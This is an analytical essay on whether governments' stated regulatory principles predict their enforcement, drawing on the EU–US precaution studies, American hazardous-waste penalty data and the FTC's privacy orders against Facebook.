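# Do Regulators' Stated Principles Predict How They Enforce Safety Obligations?

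## Stated principles, legal obligations and enforcement

A stated principle is a general regulatory philosophy that a government declares for a whole field. Governments often announce one for a new technology well before they write detailed rules for it, and longer still before they penalise anyone under those rules. China's leaders promise "inclusive and prudent" supervision of new kinds of business, European Union institutions invoke precaution, and American officials have often favoured letting innovators launch without asking first. An obligation is a specific duty that the law places on a firm and that an authority can enforce. Enforcement intensity is how often, how fast and how severely the authority acts on breaches, relative to the activity it oversees. A stated principle may be a poor guide to the obligations or their enforcement.

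A firm deciding whether to launch a product in a new market wants to know whether a regulator's stated principles predict how it enforces safety obligations. Early on, the firm may have little except speeches and strategy papers from which to guess whether it will need permission, what a breach would cost, and how soon it would have to pay. It could stay out of a market it could have entered because it expected stricter enforcement, or build a business that the regulator later dismantles because it expected more leniency. Citizens face the opposite risk, that a regulator promises precaution but ignores their complaints.

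### Three principles, as their supporters define them

Inclusive prudence (*baorong shenshen*, also translated "tolerant and prudent") is the Chinese principle of tolerating new business forms while watching for serious risk. Premier Li Keqiang urged government departments to adopt it at a State Council meeting in June 2017. According to the government's own account, *Premier Li urges inclusive attitude to further promote sharing economy* (2017), he argued that the social media platform WeChat could never have succeeded under old-fashioned regulation. The principle entered national law with the State Council's *优化营商环境条例* (2019), the Regulation on Optimizing the Business Environment, which took effect on 1 January 2020. Article 55, quoted in Liu's *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑* (2022), requires departments to apply inclusive and prudent supervision to new technologies, industries and business models.

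Yang and Liu (2025), who support "inclusive and prudent" regulation, define the two terms separately in *Coding the law for smart governance*. "Inclusiveness" gives innovators a legal observation period, and "prudence" guards against risk and sets safety boundaries. Taken at face value, this implies few specific duties and few penalties at first, then intervention in proportion to the danger, but the principle does not specify how long the observation period lasts or how much risk ends it. Both leniency and a crackdown are consistent with it, so an outsider cannot tell in advance when regulators will switch from one to the other. Liu, who supports the approach, concedes that its flexibility creates uncertainty. A Chinese law article on the principle's theory and practice, *包容审慎监管的行政法理与中国实践*, finds that local authorities often struggle to balance tolerance and prudence.

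The precautionary principle holds that scientific uncertainty about a serious harm does not rule out restricting its possible cause. The standard weak version is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Principle 15 does not require states to act. The standard strong version is the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), issued by participants at a meeting in Racine, Wisconsin. It states that precautionary measures "should be taken" against threats to health or the environment, and that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defines the strong version more tidily. Regulation should apply by presumption whenever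 a product or activity poses a serious threat, even an uncertain one, and the party creating the risk must overcome that presumption.

"Weak" and "strong" are ambiguous labels, though. *Weak and Strong Interpretations of the Precautionary Principle in the Risk Management* (Ahteensuu, 2022) identifies four tests that writers use to separate them: how much evidence of a hazard the regulator needs, who carries the burden of proof, whether precaution is optional or mandatory, and whether costs and benefits count, so a text can be strong on one test and weak on another. The burden of proof is probably the most useful test for predicting enforcement, because legislators can write it into a statute.

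The official European position is milder than the strong version of the precautionary principle. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) requires precautionary measures to be proportionate, consistent with earlier measures, open to review and based on an examination of costs and benefits. It adds that the right response is sometimes not to act. The Commission acknowledged that prior approval, which bars a product from release until an authority has cleared it, reverses the burden of proof, but it refused to make this reversal a general rule. *The precautionary principle*, a summary in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, puts the burden of showing danger on consumers in most cases, with exceptions for medicines, pesticides and food additives.

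When a regulator says it takes a precautionary approach, its enforcement could therefore follow quite different patterns. The strong version of precaution implies prior approval, so most enforcement would consist of refusing or delaying approval. Fines might even be rare, because few unapproved products would reach the market. The weak version implies hardly anything specific, because it only permits a regulator to act early.

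Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) defines the term in its title as the view that experiments with new technologies and business models should generally be allowed, with any problems addressed as they arise. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict them. Thierer prefers education, social norms and "targeted enforcement of existing legal norms" to requiring permission. One would therefore expect a regulator that holds this view to require no prior approval, impose few new duties, and enforce after the fact, meaning that it acts against a firm once a breach or harm has occurred.

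A principle about market entry may be a poor guide to how a country enforces its rules afterwards. A country can admit every product and still punish violations harshly, and the American record leans that way. In *Regulation and Regulatory Processes*, Coglianese and Kagan (2007) review the cross-national research and report that US agencies have often been more legalistic, and imposed harsher sanctions, than their counterparts in other rich democracies.

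### From a principle to a penalty

Between a speech and a fine lie a statute, then guidance, then an official's decision about one firm. People make choices at every step.

Legislators first decide whether to turn a principle into a rule about who must prove what or leave it in a preamble. Sachs contrasts chemical and drug regulation in the United States. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, as it stood when he wrote, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical, a burden he thought crippled chemical regulation. The Food and Drug Administration reviews new drugs before sale, and the manufacturer bears the burden of proof. Since the United States has both systems, a national philosophy cannot explain the difference between them.

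Legislators often leave others to decide what a principle requires. Shanghai Municipality (2020) wrote inclusive prudence into Article 54 of its own business environment regulation, which requires departments to set rules and standards for each category of new business and so leaves most of the content to them. The European Commission's guidelines on precaution changed no legislation, and the Commission openly left decision-makers and ultimately the courts to "flesh out" the principle.

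In *Managing Discretion*, a review of research on how officials use their powers, Black (2001) finds that internal policy documents alone are unlikely to have much effect on inspectors. Peer pressure and an agency's idea of a good officer have more influence. She also argues that precise rules do not eliminate discretion, which exists "both within and between rules". Words like "reasonable" or "suitable" give officials discretion openly, but a large number of detailed rules can also increase it, because there are more of them than anyone can monitor.

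The official handling a case makes the last choice, which is whether there is a breach at all. Inspectors commonly tolerate a shortfall for a while, or overlook an occasional lapse by a firm with a good record. Black also writes that they hesitate to go to court because the officer gives up control of the case, the agency may lose, and even a win can set a precedent for a lower standard than the agency wanted. Because officials have this discretion, two agencies with identical statutes could end up with very different enforcement records.

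### Measuring enforcement

Several quantities help to describe such a record:

- approvals refused or delayed
- inspections
- cases opened
- the share of cases, or of known breaches, that end in a sanction
- the penalty relative to the firm's revenue
- the time from breach to decision

Inspection counts and legal powers can each mislead if used alone to measure enforcement. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (Carrigan and Harrington, 2015) cites a study of American water pollution inspections by Eric Helland. Some inspections were cursory visits never intended to find a violation, while others were expensive examinations with emissions samples, and a simple count treats the two alike. Legal powers are no better as a proxy. Black recounts a study of 101 Australian agencies in which John Braithwaite and colleagues identified a group they called "benign big guns", which had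 the power to close a business or revoke its licence but had almost never used it. Most of the 101 agencies were "token enforcers", which made perfunctory inspections and imposed occasional, perfunctory sanctions.

Fines are an especially unreliable measure for comparing different kinds of regime. A regulator that refuses half of all applications may never fine anybody, so a ranking by fines would put it among the most lax. Ten fines are also a far higher rate in an industry of twenty firms than in one of ten thousand.

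For after-the-fact enforcement, two of the measures combine into the expected sanction, which is the probability that a breach is punished multiplied by the size of the penalty. In a simplified, invented example, two regulators always set penalties at the legal cap. The first has a cap of 100 million and punishes 1% of breaches, so a firm considering a breach faces an expected sanction of 1 million. The second has a cap of 10 million but punishes 20% of breaches, so the expected sanction is 2 million. The second deters more, even though the first has a cap ten times higher. To match it, the first would have to punish 2% of breaches or double its cap. Carrigan and Harrington apply the same arithmetic to detection, concluding that a regulator that can find only half of all violations should set the penalty twice as high.

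The calculation assumes that a firm knows the probability and size of a penalty and cares only about their product. A cautious firm might give more weight to a remote chance of losing 100 million, and many firms know neither number. Carrigan and Harrington describe a survey of 233 companies in which employees could often recall one penalty against another firm but generally underestimated how frequent and how large penalties were. Fear of punishment may not be the main motive anyway. Coglianese and Kagan report that Braithwaite and Toni Makkai studied Australian nursing homes and found that the staff's sense of duty explained compliance better than the threat of inspections and sanctions did. Enforcement still affects behavior. In one study of American pulp and paper mills, each inspection brought a 20% fall in average pollutant discharges. The expected sanction is best read as a measure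 of the pressure a regulator applies, not of how firms respond to it.

The two terms may also work against each other. Black observes that a sanction can be too strong to be credible. A regulator could plausibly revoke the licence of one small lender among many, but everyone involved knew that revoking British Telecom's was not a credible threat. A legislature that raises a maximum penalty to show resolve could therefore make that penalty less likely to be used.

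### Four accounts of the link

If a government announces a principle and later enforcement appears consistent with it, there are at least two possible explanations.

On the first account, the binding default, the principle takes effect through law, as a burden of proof or a default outcome. Its effect then depends on what happens when an agency does nothing. A product that needs prior approval stays off the market, whereas the chemicals law that Sachs criticises left the chemical on sale. If this account is right, the pattern of enforcement should persist through a change of government while the statute remains in force, and should shift when legislators move the burden of proof.

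The same political leadership may instead produce both the stated principle and the level of enforcement, with the wording itself having no effect. Ronald Reagan won the presidency denouncing "excessive government regulation" and appointed a new head of the federal workplace safety agency, whose fines then declined. Coglianese and Kagan also cite evidence that state officials imposed more frequent and larger workplace safety penalties where Democrats held the governorship and the legislature. If political leadership is the cause, enforcement should change with the people in charge even when the law stays the same. Those people include legislators as well as the executive. Democrats in Congress held aggressive oversight hearings in 1982 and 1983, and soon, with Reagan still president, federal environmental clean-up orders and criminal prosecutions rose above their levels under the previous,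 Democratic administration. A forecast based on Reagan's stated philosophy would have predicted a decline.

A stated principle can also be symbolic, meaning that it reassures an audience without changing enforcement. The idea goes back to the political scientist Murray Edelman. Coglianese and Kagan partly accept it, because politicians have typically been keener to announce regulatory programmes than to fund them. But they also think it is easy to overstate, and point to steep falls in coal-mining deaths under regulation. A statement looks symbolic if it brings no new duties, staff or money, and if the rates of inspections and sanctions are the same before and after the announcement. A new field has no earlier rates, so it has to be compared with a neighbouring field where nobody made an announcement.

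Delayed reversal is the most dangerous possibility for a firm that believed the regulator's announcement. Early tolerance lets harm build until a crisis brings harsh enforcement, so the principle predicts the first years well and then fails badly. Regulators come under pressure to punish after a serious accident or a press exposé, and Black adds that the tough phase might last only as long as the public attention. China's treatment of its internet platforms is an obvious candidate. TechNode's *Chinese premier Li Keqiang expresses support for platform economy* (2023) describes a possible loosening of a "tech crackdown that began two years ago". Evidence for delayed reversal would be low enforcement, then visible harm, then a spike in enforcement, all under the same leaders. A spike that followed an election, with no crisis before it, would point to a common cause instead.

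The accounts can also overlap. New leaders may write their philosophy into a rule about the burden of proof. The common cause account then explains how the regime began, and the binding default account explains why it continued after those leaders left.

### What else drives enforcement

Most researchers on enforcement start from factors other than stated principles. Robert Kagan's 1994 work, which Coglianese and Kagan draw on, as do Carrigan and Harrington, identifies three sets of factors: the legal design of the programme, the agency's task and its capacity to carry it out, and the political environment. The first and third overlap with two of the four accounts, binding default and common cause. The second has no counterpart among the four. It covers how easily an agency can detect violations, how serious those violations are, and what sort of firms the agency deals with.

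Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite tested whether familiarity discourages punishment, and Black reports that Australian agencies used formal sanctions less when they regulated few firms, a uniform industry, or the same firms repeatedly. Most studies also find that regulators sanction small firms more readily than large ones, perhaps because large firms can appeal, lobby and complain to the inspector's superiors. A regulator that oversees a few large companies might therefore rarely penalise them, whatever its philosophy. Black doubts that a lack of resources alone explains a low number of prosecutions, since agencies that value prosecution tend to find the money for it.

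In 2001, before listing the influences on enforcement, Black wrote that predictive models had "so far proved elusive". This was about agencies that researchers had observed closely, and a slogan provides much less information than such observation.

Case studies can help to separate the accounts because they show the order of events, but they cannot show how often stated principles predict enforcement. The ten cases that follow, from American internet policy to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), are prominent, and cases usually become prominent because of a record fine, a ban or a sudden change of course. Few people write books about fields where a regulator announced a principle and then quietly followed or ignored it. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, found this problem in the familiar picture of a cautious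 Europe and a reactive America, which rested on single examples such as genetically modified food. They looked at more risks and found that Europe was stricter about hormones in beef, while the United States was stricter about mad cow disease in donated blood. They concluded that the particular risk mattered more than the national regime. Wiener and other colleagues later compared Europe and the United States on a random sample of risks.

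## What statistical comparisons of regulation find

In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) picked 100 risks at random and assessed whether Europe or the United States regulated each one more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. Nobody had compiled a suitable list of risks to sample from, so they combined 374 existing lists, most of them from academic research on how people perceive danger. After merging duplicates and discarding entries too vague to regulate, they had 2,878 risks, mostly environmental, health and safety ones.

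Wiener, Hammitt and two co-editors later published the results alongside a dozen case studies in a book, *The Reality of Precaution* (2011). In a summary of the book under the same title, Fabry and Garbasso (2014) report that the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 committed the European Union to base its environmental policy on the precautionary principle, which the United States does not formally endorse. This difference makes the comparison a useful test, because if stated principles predict obligations, European rules should have become stricter than American ones.

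### Scoring a hundred risks

Two researchers separately scored all 100 risks for each year, then settled their differences by discussion. A risk scored +1 if the European rules were stricter, −1 if the American rules were, and 0 if they were equally strict or the researchers could not tell. The European rules included national as well as EU law, and the American rules included state law.

The score reflects how early each side acts as well as how strictly, because the side that acts first earns a point each year until the other adopts an equally strict rule. Suppose Europe restricted a chemical in 1980 and the United States adopted an equally strict rule in 1990. Europe would score +1 in each year from 1980 to 1989 and 0 in the rest, an average of 10/35, or 0.29. If the American rule had been weaker, Europe would have kept scoring +1 through 2004, for an average of 25/35, or 0.71. The method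 doesn't measure the size of the gap, so a slightly stricter rule earns the same point as a far stricter one.

The researchers also rated their confidence in each score from 0 to 3, multiplied the score by that rating, and rescaled the result to run from −1 to +1. A European lead with a confidence rating of 1 therefore counts as 0.33. They preferred these weighted scores because information on older European rules was often patchy.

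Averaged over all risks and years, the weighted score was 0.04 and the unweighted score was −0.02, neither significantly different from zero. Between the first five years and the last five, the weighted average moved towards Europe by 0.06 and the unweighted average by 0.12.

Those are small shifts. A risk that changes sides completely goes from −1 to +1, a change of 2, which moves the average of 100 risks by 0.02. Three such risks would produce the whole weighted shift of 0.06, and six would produce the unweighted shift of 0.12. In reality many more than six risks moved, but they moved in both directions and mostly cancelled out:

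| Pattern, 1970 to 2004 | Risks out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Moved towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Moved towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Oscillated or followed another complex pattern | 12 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |

The 33 ties include 12 risks, among them dieting and rodeo performing, for which the researchers found no information about regulation. Without those, 21 ties remain.

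Even the small shift towards Europe is uncertain. Hammitt and colleagues found that the change between 1989 and 2004 was significant only at the 10% level on the unweighted scores, and not significant on the weighted ones. The shift could partly be an artefact, because the US-based team had more trouble finding European rules from the 1970s than American ones, which would make the United States look stricter in that decade than it was. The two scorers also disagreed about the overall level by 0.10 on average, more than the weighted shift, although both found the same slight trend after about 1990.

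Two details bear on stated principles. Reagan had campaigned against excessive regulation, yet American rules became stricter relative to European ones during the 1980s, which surprised the researchers. The shift towards greater relative strictness in Europe was largest for ecological risks, which the Maastricht commitment covered most directly, at 0.19, compared with 0.07 for health risks and 0.05 for safety risks. The principle may have had a modest effect, but the general shift began around 1990, before the treaty, and 39 of the 45 ecological risks also count as both health and safety risks, so the categories are hard to separate.

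The scores are also relative, so the average would not have moved if both sides had tightened their rules equally. The near-zero result therefore shows that Europe's announced principle did not set its rules apart from America's, but it doesn't show whether European rules would have been laxer without the principle.

Hammitt and colleagues scored rules by their date of enactment and did not examine compliance or enforcement. They say their results reflect "announced standards more than actual standards in practice". A government that enacted strict rules and then ignored them would score as highly precautionary. The study therefore tests only whether stated principles match legal obligations. Given the evidence that American agencies have often imposed harsher sanctions, equal scores might hide stricter American regulation in practice.

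### Vogel's rival reading

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, originated the idea that Europe had replaced America as the stricter regulator. He restated it at book length in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), after the statistical study appeared. He argues that American health, safety and environmental rules were generally stricter from 1960 to 1990, and that European ones have been stricter since. He contrasts early American rules on car emissions and ozone-depleting chemicals with later European ones on beef hormones, toxic chemicals and, most famously, genetically modified food.

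Vogel's *The Politics of Precaution* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), his own short version of the argument, gives three causes. Public alarm about risks grew in Europe relative to the United States. American politicians split along party lines over regulation, while conservative politicians in Europe often continued to back strict rules. American law increasingly required formal risk assessment before a new rule, while European officials gained more freedom to act on uncertain evidence. The first two causes fit the common cause account, in which the same politics produces both the principle and the rules. The third, a change in legal criteria, is closer to a binding default.

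Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, object that the legal criteria changed at the wrong time to fit Vogel's account. Presidents Carter and Reagan introduced cost-benefit reviews of new rules at least a decade before 1990, Vogel's turning point, and the EU followed in 2001. If such reviews restrain precaution, they should have restrained it in America before 1990 and in Europe afterwards.

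The two camps mostly agree about individual cases. Both find Europe stricter since 1990 on beef hormones, genetically modified food, climate change and chemicals. They disagree about how far anyone can generalise from these cases. Vogel limits his claim to important risks that businesses cause, and he and the reviewer Adam Burgess suspect that a random sample includes so many trivial risks that it obscures the important ones.

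The list of sampled risks, which Fabry and Garbasso reproduce with the weighted scores, gives this complaint some support. Sake scores −0.67 and air pollution −0.33, so sake moves the overall average towards America twice as much as air pollution does. The list also includes snowboarding. Some entries are near-duplicates. Roller coasters, amusement park rides and "circuses and amusement and theme parks" are three separate risks with identical scores, and four entries on genetic engineering and biotechnology also share a score. The sample probably holds fewer than 100 independent pieces of evidence.

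Wiener and colleagues reply that at least 80 of the 100 risks stem directly or indirectly from business, and that only five of those 80 (6%) show a full reversal from American to European leadership, hardly more than the 5% in the whole sample. But a full reversal is a narrow test of Vogel's thesis. Morag-Levine (2014) notes in *The History of Precaution* that Vogel claims a literal switch only for risks that America had regulated first. Neither side had strict rules on climate change or genetically modified food before Europe acted, so those cases support his thesis without being reversals.

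On importance, they answer that Vogel's claim would hold only if the 5% or 6% of risks behind the net trend mattered many times more than all the others. This seems too quick, because 5% is what remains after movements in opposite directions have cancelled out. The pattern counts alone give a net unweighted shift of 0.11. If the 21 risks that moved towards Europe each counted three times, the shift would grow to about 0.44. If the 14 that moved towards America counted three times instead, the result would be a shift of about 0.15 towards America. Modest differences in importance could therefore change the result considerably in either direction.

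Neither side has supplied a full set of weights for the importance of each risk. Wiener and colleagues do have a good argument that some weights would make America look stricter. Measured by illness and death, the largest risks in either book are arguably tobacco and fine particles in the air, and America has been stricter on both since 1990. Vogel's version looks better if importance means political prominence, one of the measures he allows. A firm whose product is likely to become politically prominent might reasonably pay more attention to his cases than to the average.

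Morag-Levine criticises both books on different grounds. They measure precaution by how early and strictly regulators act, as though the principle required action. In practice, the EU has mostly used it to defend its authority to act when trading partners challenge its rules. Challenges in European courts claiming that a rule is too weak have been rare and mostly unsuccessful. On this reading, the principle could have legal force in disputes without making the average rule stricter.

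It has limits even as a defence. The EU banned hormone-treated beef in 1985, although a scientific working group had found no health risk. The United States took the dispute to the World Trade Organization and won. The EU kept its ban and accepted retaliatory tariffs on up to about $100 million of its exports a year, according to Fabry and Garbasso.

American officials' statements were no better a guide to what regulators did. In 2003 John Graham, then head of the federal office that reviews regulations, called the precautionary principle "a mythical concept, perhaps like a unicorn". Yet the Food and Drug Administration refused blood donations from anyone who had spent more than three months in Britain between 1980 and 1996, and called this rule against mad cow disease a "precautionary measure". No study had yet shown that blood could transmit the disease between people.

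### One programme, two kinds of enforcer

To measure how much enforcement itself varies, a researcher needs a case where different enforcers apply roughly the same obligations. Atlas (2007), in *Enforcement Principles and Environmental Agencies*, found one in American hazardous-waste law. Under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, a state can be authorised to run the programme itself if it enacts laws at least as strict as the federal ones. In states without authorisation, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces the rules directly. Atlas analysed 6,048 penalties from 1986 to 1999, of which authorities in 32 states imposed 4,978 and the EPA 1,070.

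He compared each state with the EPA regional office responsible for it, using a separate regression for each state. The regressions controlled for the seriousness, number and type of violations, the firm's earlier record, and political and economic conditions. He then used the results to estimate what the EPA would have charged in each of the states' cases.

Penalties were significantly lower than the EPA's in 21 of the 32 states, significantly higher in two, and not significantly different in nine. The average state penalty was $30,718, which is 62% less than the estimated $80,829 the EPA would have imposed for the same cases. The medians differed by a larger percentage, at $7,868 for the states and $27,399 for the EPA.

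The EPA's penalties might be higher because it takes the worst cases, in ways that the controls miss. To check this, Atlas separated out 361 federal penalties for violations that only the EPA had authority to pursue, where it could not leave routine cases to the states. These penalties did not differ significantly from those the EPA imposed where a state could have acted. When he dropped the highest tenth of all penalties, those of 17 states were still significantly lower than the EPA's. Selection of cases probably explains some of the gap, but not most of it.

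The states and the EPA enforced the same obligations with slightly different powers to punish. For most of the period, federal law allowed penalties of up to $25,000 per violation per day, while states needed a maximum of at least $10,000. Twelve states had a lower maximum than the EPA for at least part of the period. Some states also lacked explicit authority to recover what a firm had saved by breaking the rules. But Atlas saw no clear pattern linking lower maximums to lower penalties.

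A bigger limitation is that Atlas measured only the size of penalties, while the expected sanction also depends on how often breaches are punished. A state that punished three times as many breaches as the EPA, with penalties 38% as large, would apply slightly more pressure than the EPA did. Atlas defends the choice by arguing that dollar amounts are comparable everywhere, whereas inspections vary in thoroughness.

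The EPA's stated position was that states' penalties must be at least equivalent to those the federal act provides for. But it had dropped a proposal to require equal maximum penalties after the states objected, and it did not require states to have a written penalty policy. Reviews in the 1980s and 1990s also repeatedly found that the EPA's own staff had widely disregarded its penalty guidance.

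Supervision may have had more effect than the announcement. Of the 11 states without significantly lower penalties, four were in the Midwestern region overseen by the EPA's Chicago office, which had a reputation for stepping in quickly when a state did too little. Four of the other seven had an EPA regional office, and Atlas suggests that being nearby makes it easier for the EPA to watch state officials.

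Penalties also varied with party control in 20 of the 32 states, and were usually higher where Democrats held both the executive and the legislature. Unemployment and the economic weight of the industries producing the waste usually made no detectable difference. At the federal level, the EPA's average penalty fell by 51%, other things being equal, after Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, while the same Democratic president remained in office. Atlas thinks pressure from Congress and cuts to enforcement funds may explain the fall, although one change of control is too little evidence to rule out other causes.

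## The United States internet and the Federal Trade Commission

When the internet opened to business in the 1990s, the American government announced that it wanted as few new rules as possible. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, had no general privacy law to apply, whereas the states and the EPA had the same detailed hazardous-waste rules to enforce. Two decades later the FTC obtained a $5 billion penalty from Facebook, then the largest privacy penalty in the world.

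### The 1997 Framework and its exceptions

In July 1997 the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which set out five principles for a "non-regulatory, market-oriented approach". Under these principles, the private sector should lead and governments should avoid undue restrictions. Where governments had to act, they should aim for a simple, predictable and minimal legal environment. They should also respect the internet's decentralised character and treat online commerce as a global matter. President Clinton directed the heads of departments and agencies to follow these principles in any action on electronic commerce (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997).

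The detailed policy was less uniform than the principles. The White House backed industry self-regulation on general privacy and proposed no law, but said it would reconsider if self-regulation failed. It asked industry to act promptly on children's data and warned that the government might otherwise have to step in. It called government action appropriate for consumer fraud and wanted to prosecute deceptive practices online.

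Later law and policy matched these differences quite well. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998, but the government continued to rely on self-regulation for everyone else's data. NTIA's *Elements of Effective Self-Regulation for Protection of Privacy* (1998), a discussion draft from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, described how companies could reach an acceptable level of protection. Congress had still not passed a general privacy law by 2020, when a federal court approved the Facebook settlement. A firm that read past the five principles to the chapters on privacy and consumers could therefore have predicted the main obligations, but it would have had more trouble predicting what the FTC would do with its power over deception.

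### From a broken promise to a legal duty

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC (2025) defines a deceptive practice as a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit to consumers or competition outweighs. Neither definition mentions privacy. The FTC gets from there to a privacy obligation in several steps:

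1. A company publishes a privacy policy or offers a privacy setting. It may have had no duty to promise anything in particular, but it has now made a statement that can mislead people.
2. The company uses the data in a way that contradicts the statement. The FTC investigates, usually in private, and can issue a complaint if it has "reason to believe" that the company broke the law.
3. The company settles. It signs a consent agreement without admitting liability and gives up its right to judicial review. The FTC normally takes public comments for 30 days before deciding whether to make the order final.
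4. The final order adds duties that no statute contains, such as running a privacy programme and paying for outside audits. These orders often last 20 years.
5. If the company violates the order, it owes a civil penalty for each violation, in an amount that a federal court sets.

A first deception therefore normally carries no civil penalty, so a higher chance of detection does not raise the expected penalty. The company still faces legal costs and years of paperwork.

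A consent order also binds only the company that signed it. The FTC can seek penalties from other companies that knowingly copy a practice it has ruled unlawful, but only if it made that ruling in a litigated case. Other companies can take a settlement as a warning, but it doesn't expose them to fines. The FTC could instead write a general rule and seek penalties from anyone who knowingly broke it. To write one, it must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent and must offer hearings with limited rights of cross-examination.

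Basing duties on promises also puts few duties on companies that promise little. The ban on unfair practices covers some of that gap, but the FTC then has to show substantial injury, which is often hard when the harm is a loss of privacy.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) restricts the collection of personal information from children under 13 without a parent's consent, regardless of what the company has promised. A company can face civil penalties for a first violation.

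### Facebook's first order

In 2011, the FTC issued an eight-count complaint against Facebook. According to *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019), the agency charged that Facebook had made public some information, such as lists of friends, that users had marked as private. Facebook had also told users that outside apps would see only the data they needed, when the apps could see nearly everything.

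The parties settled, and the order became final in August 2012. According to the FTC's (2012) summary, Facebook had to give clear notice and get express consent before sharing information beyond a user's privacy settings. It also had to maintain a comprehensive privacy programme and commission an independent privacy audit every two years. One commissioner, J. Thomas Rosch, dissented, partly because he thought the settlement was vague about apps written by outside developers. The three commissioners who approved the settlement believed it covered those apps.

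Apps were the main problem. The FTC (2019) alleged that four months after the order became final, Facebook removed a notice from its central privacy settings page. The notice had told users that whatever they shared with friends could also reach the apps those friends used. The sharing continued, even for users who chose the most restrictive setting, unless they found a separate page for apps and opted out there. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop developers from collecting data about the friends of an app's users. It then privately gave existing apps another year, and the FTC alleged that Facebook kept sharing such data until at least June 2018.

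The audits did not stop the alleged violations. Chopra points out that PricewaterhouseCoopers was assessing Facebook's compliance while they took place. The FTC announced its investigation only in March 2018, after journalists reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had harvested data on millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. That was more than five years after the first alleged breach. The penalty came in July 2019, more than six and a half years after that breach.

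### How large $5 billion was

Facebook settled again, without admitting the allegations. The FTC presented the penalty as almost 20 times the largest that any authority had previously imposed for a privacy or data security violation. Other comparisons make it look larger or smaller:

| Compared with | The $5 billion penalty was |
|---|---|
| Google's 2012 penalty for breaching an FTC order, $22.5 million | 222 times as large |
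| The largest earlier civil penalty won for the FTC, $168 million | 30 times as large |
| Facebook's after-tax profit in 2018 | nearly a quarter |
| Facebook's revenue in 2018, $55.8 billion | 9%, or about 33 days' worth |

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020), which approved the settlement, the government put the penalty at $5.56 per violation. That implies about 900 million violations. Chopra gives the legal maximum as $42,530 per violation, so the theoretical limit was about $38 trillion. Nobody could have collected that much, and the maximum was no guide to what a court would award. This is an extreme case of Black's point that a sanction can be too strong to be credible. The $168 million penalty, from a trial court's 2017 judgment against the satellite television company Dish Network, worked out at only $2.54 per violation.

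The commissioners approved the deal by three votes to two. The majority were Republicans, and both Democrats, Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, thought it too lenient.

Chopra's best argument compares the penalty with Facebook's gains. He writes that in 2012 the FTC made Google pay more than five times what it gained by violating an FTC order. At that ratio, $5 billion would be enough only if Facebook had gained less than $1 billion. He believed that Facebook's true exposure was far greater, and he noted that the majority cited no analysis of the gains. By Carrigan and Harrington's arithmetic, even a penalty of five times the gain makes breaking the rules unprofitable on average only if the regulator catches more than one violation in five. Without an estimate of the gains or the chance of detection, it is hard to say whether Facebook lost money from its conduct.

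He also objected to the new order, which lasts 20 years. It requires Facebook to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch, to set up an independent privacy committee on its board, and to have its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, certify compliance every quarter. A false certification would expose him to civil and criminal penalties. But Facebook decides how much risk to users is acceptable, as long as it documents the decision. Chopra compared this to asking carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seatbelts instead of installing them. The comparison is a little unfair, since the order contains some firm limits, such as a ban on targeting advertising with phone numbers that people supplied for security purposes. Chopra conceded that such provisions are meaningful but said they address particular lapses and don't restrict the collection of data for advertising.

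Both dissenters attacked the release from liability. The settlement resolved all the consumer protection claims under Section 5 that the FTC knew of before 12 June 2019, including claims against Facebook's officers and directors. Slaughter called the release "unjustified by our investigation" (Los Angeles Times, 2019). She also argued that naming an executive as a defendant can deter executives at other companies too (quoted in the National Law Review). Chopra said that the majority cited no deposition of Zuckerberg or any other Facebook officer.

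The majority defended the settlement on the grounds that a trial might have produced less. Facebook, which wanted the settlement approved, told the court that the penalty was "orders of magnitude" above what the FTC could reasonably have won. But the government also appeared to concede that it was unlikely to get more at trial, and the judge saw no reason to doubt this. He found the alleged conduct "stunning" but approved the deal under a deferential standard. He wrote that the allegations called into question the adequacy of the law, but that this was a matter for Congress.

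If he was right, the dissenters were partly blaming the commissioners for the limits of the statute. That defence is stronger for the size of the penalty than for the release of the executives, because the FTC could have questioned Zuckerberg under oath before deciding whether to release him.

### Children's data, 2019 to 2026

The FTC next tried to restrain Facebook, by then called Meta, in May 2023, when it proposed to rewrite the 2020 order and ban the company from making money from data about minors. It cited its authority to reopen an order when facts or law have changed or the public interest requires it. A standing order can thus let the FTC impose new obligations on one company that Congress has not enacted for anyone else.

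All three commissioners then in office voted for the proposal, but one of them, Alvaro Bedoya, doubted whether the provision on minors' data was closely enough related to the earlier violations. Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* made a similar complaint more bluntly, and noted that the agency had recently been losing court cases about its powers. In one of them, *AMG*, the Supreme Court held in 2021 that the FTC could not use its main route to federal court to recover money for consumers. Chopra had listed that route among the FTC's options against Facebook. Without it, the agency has even less financial leverage over first offenders than it had in 2019.

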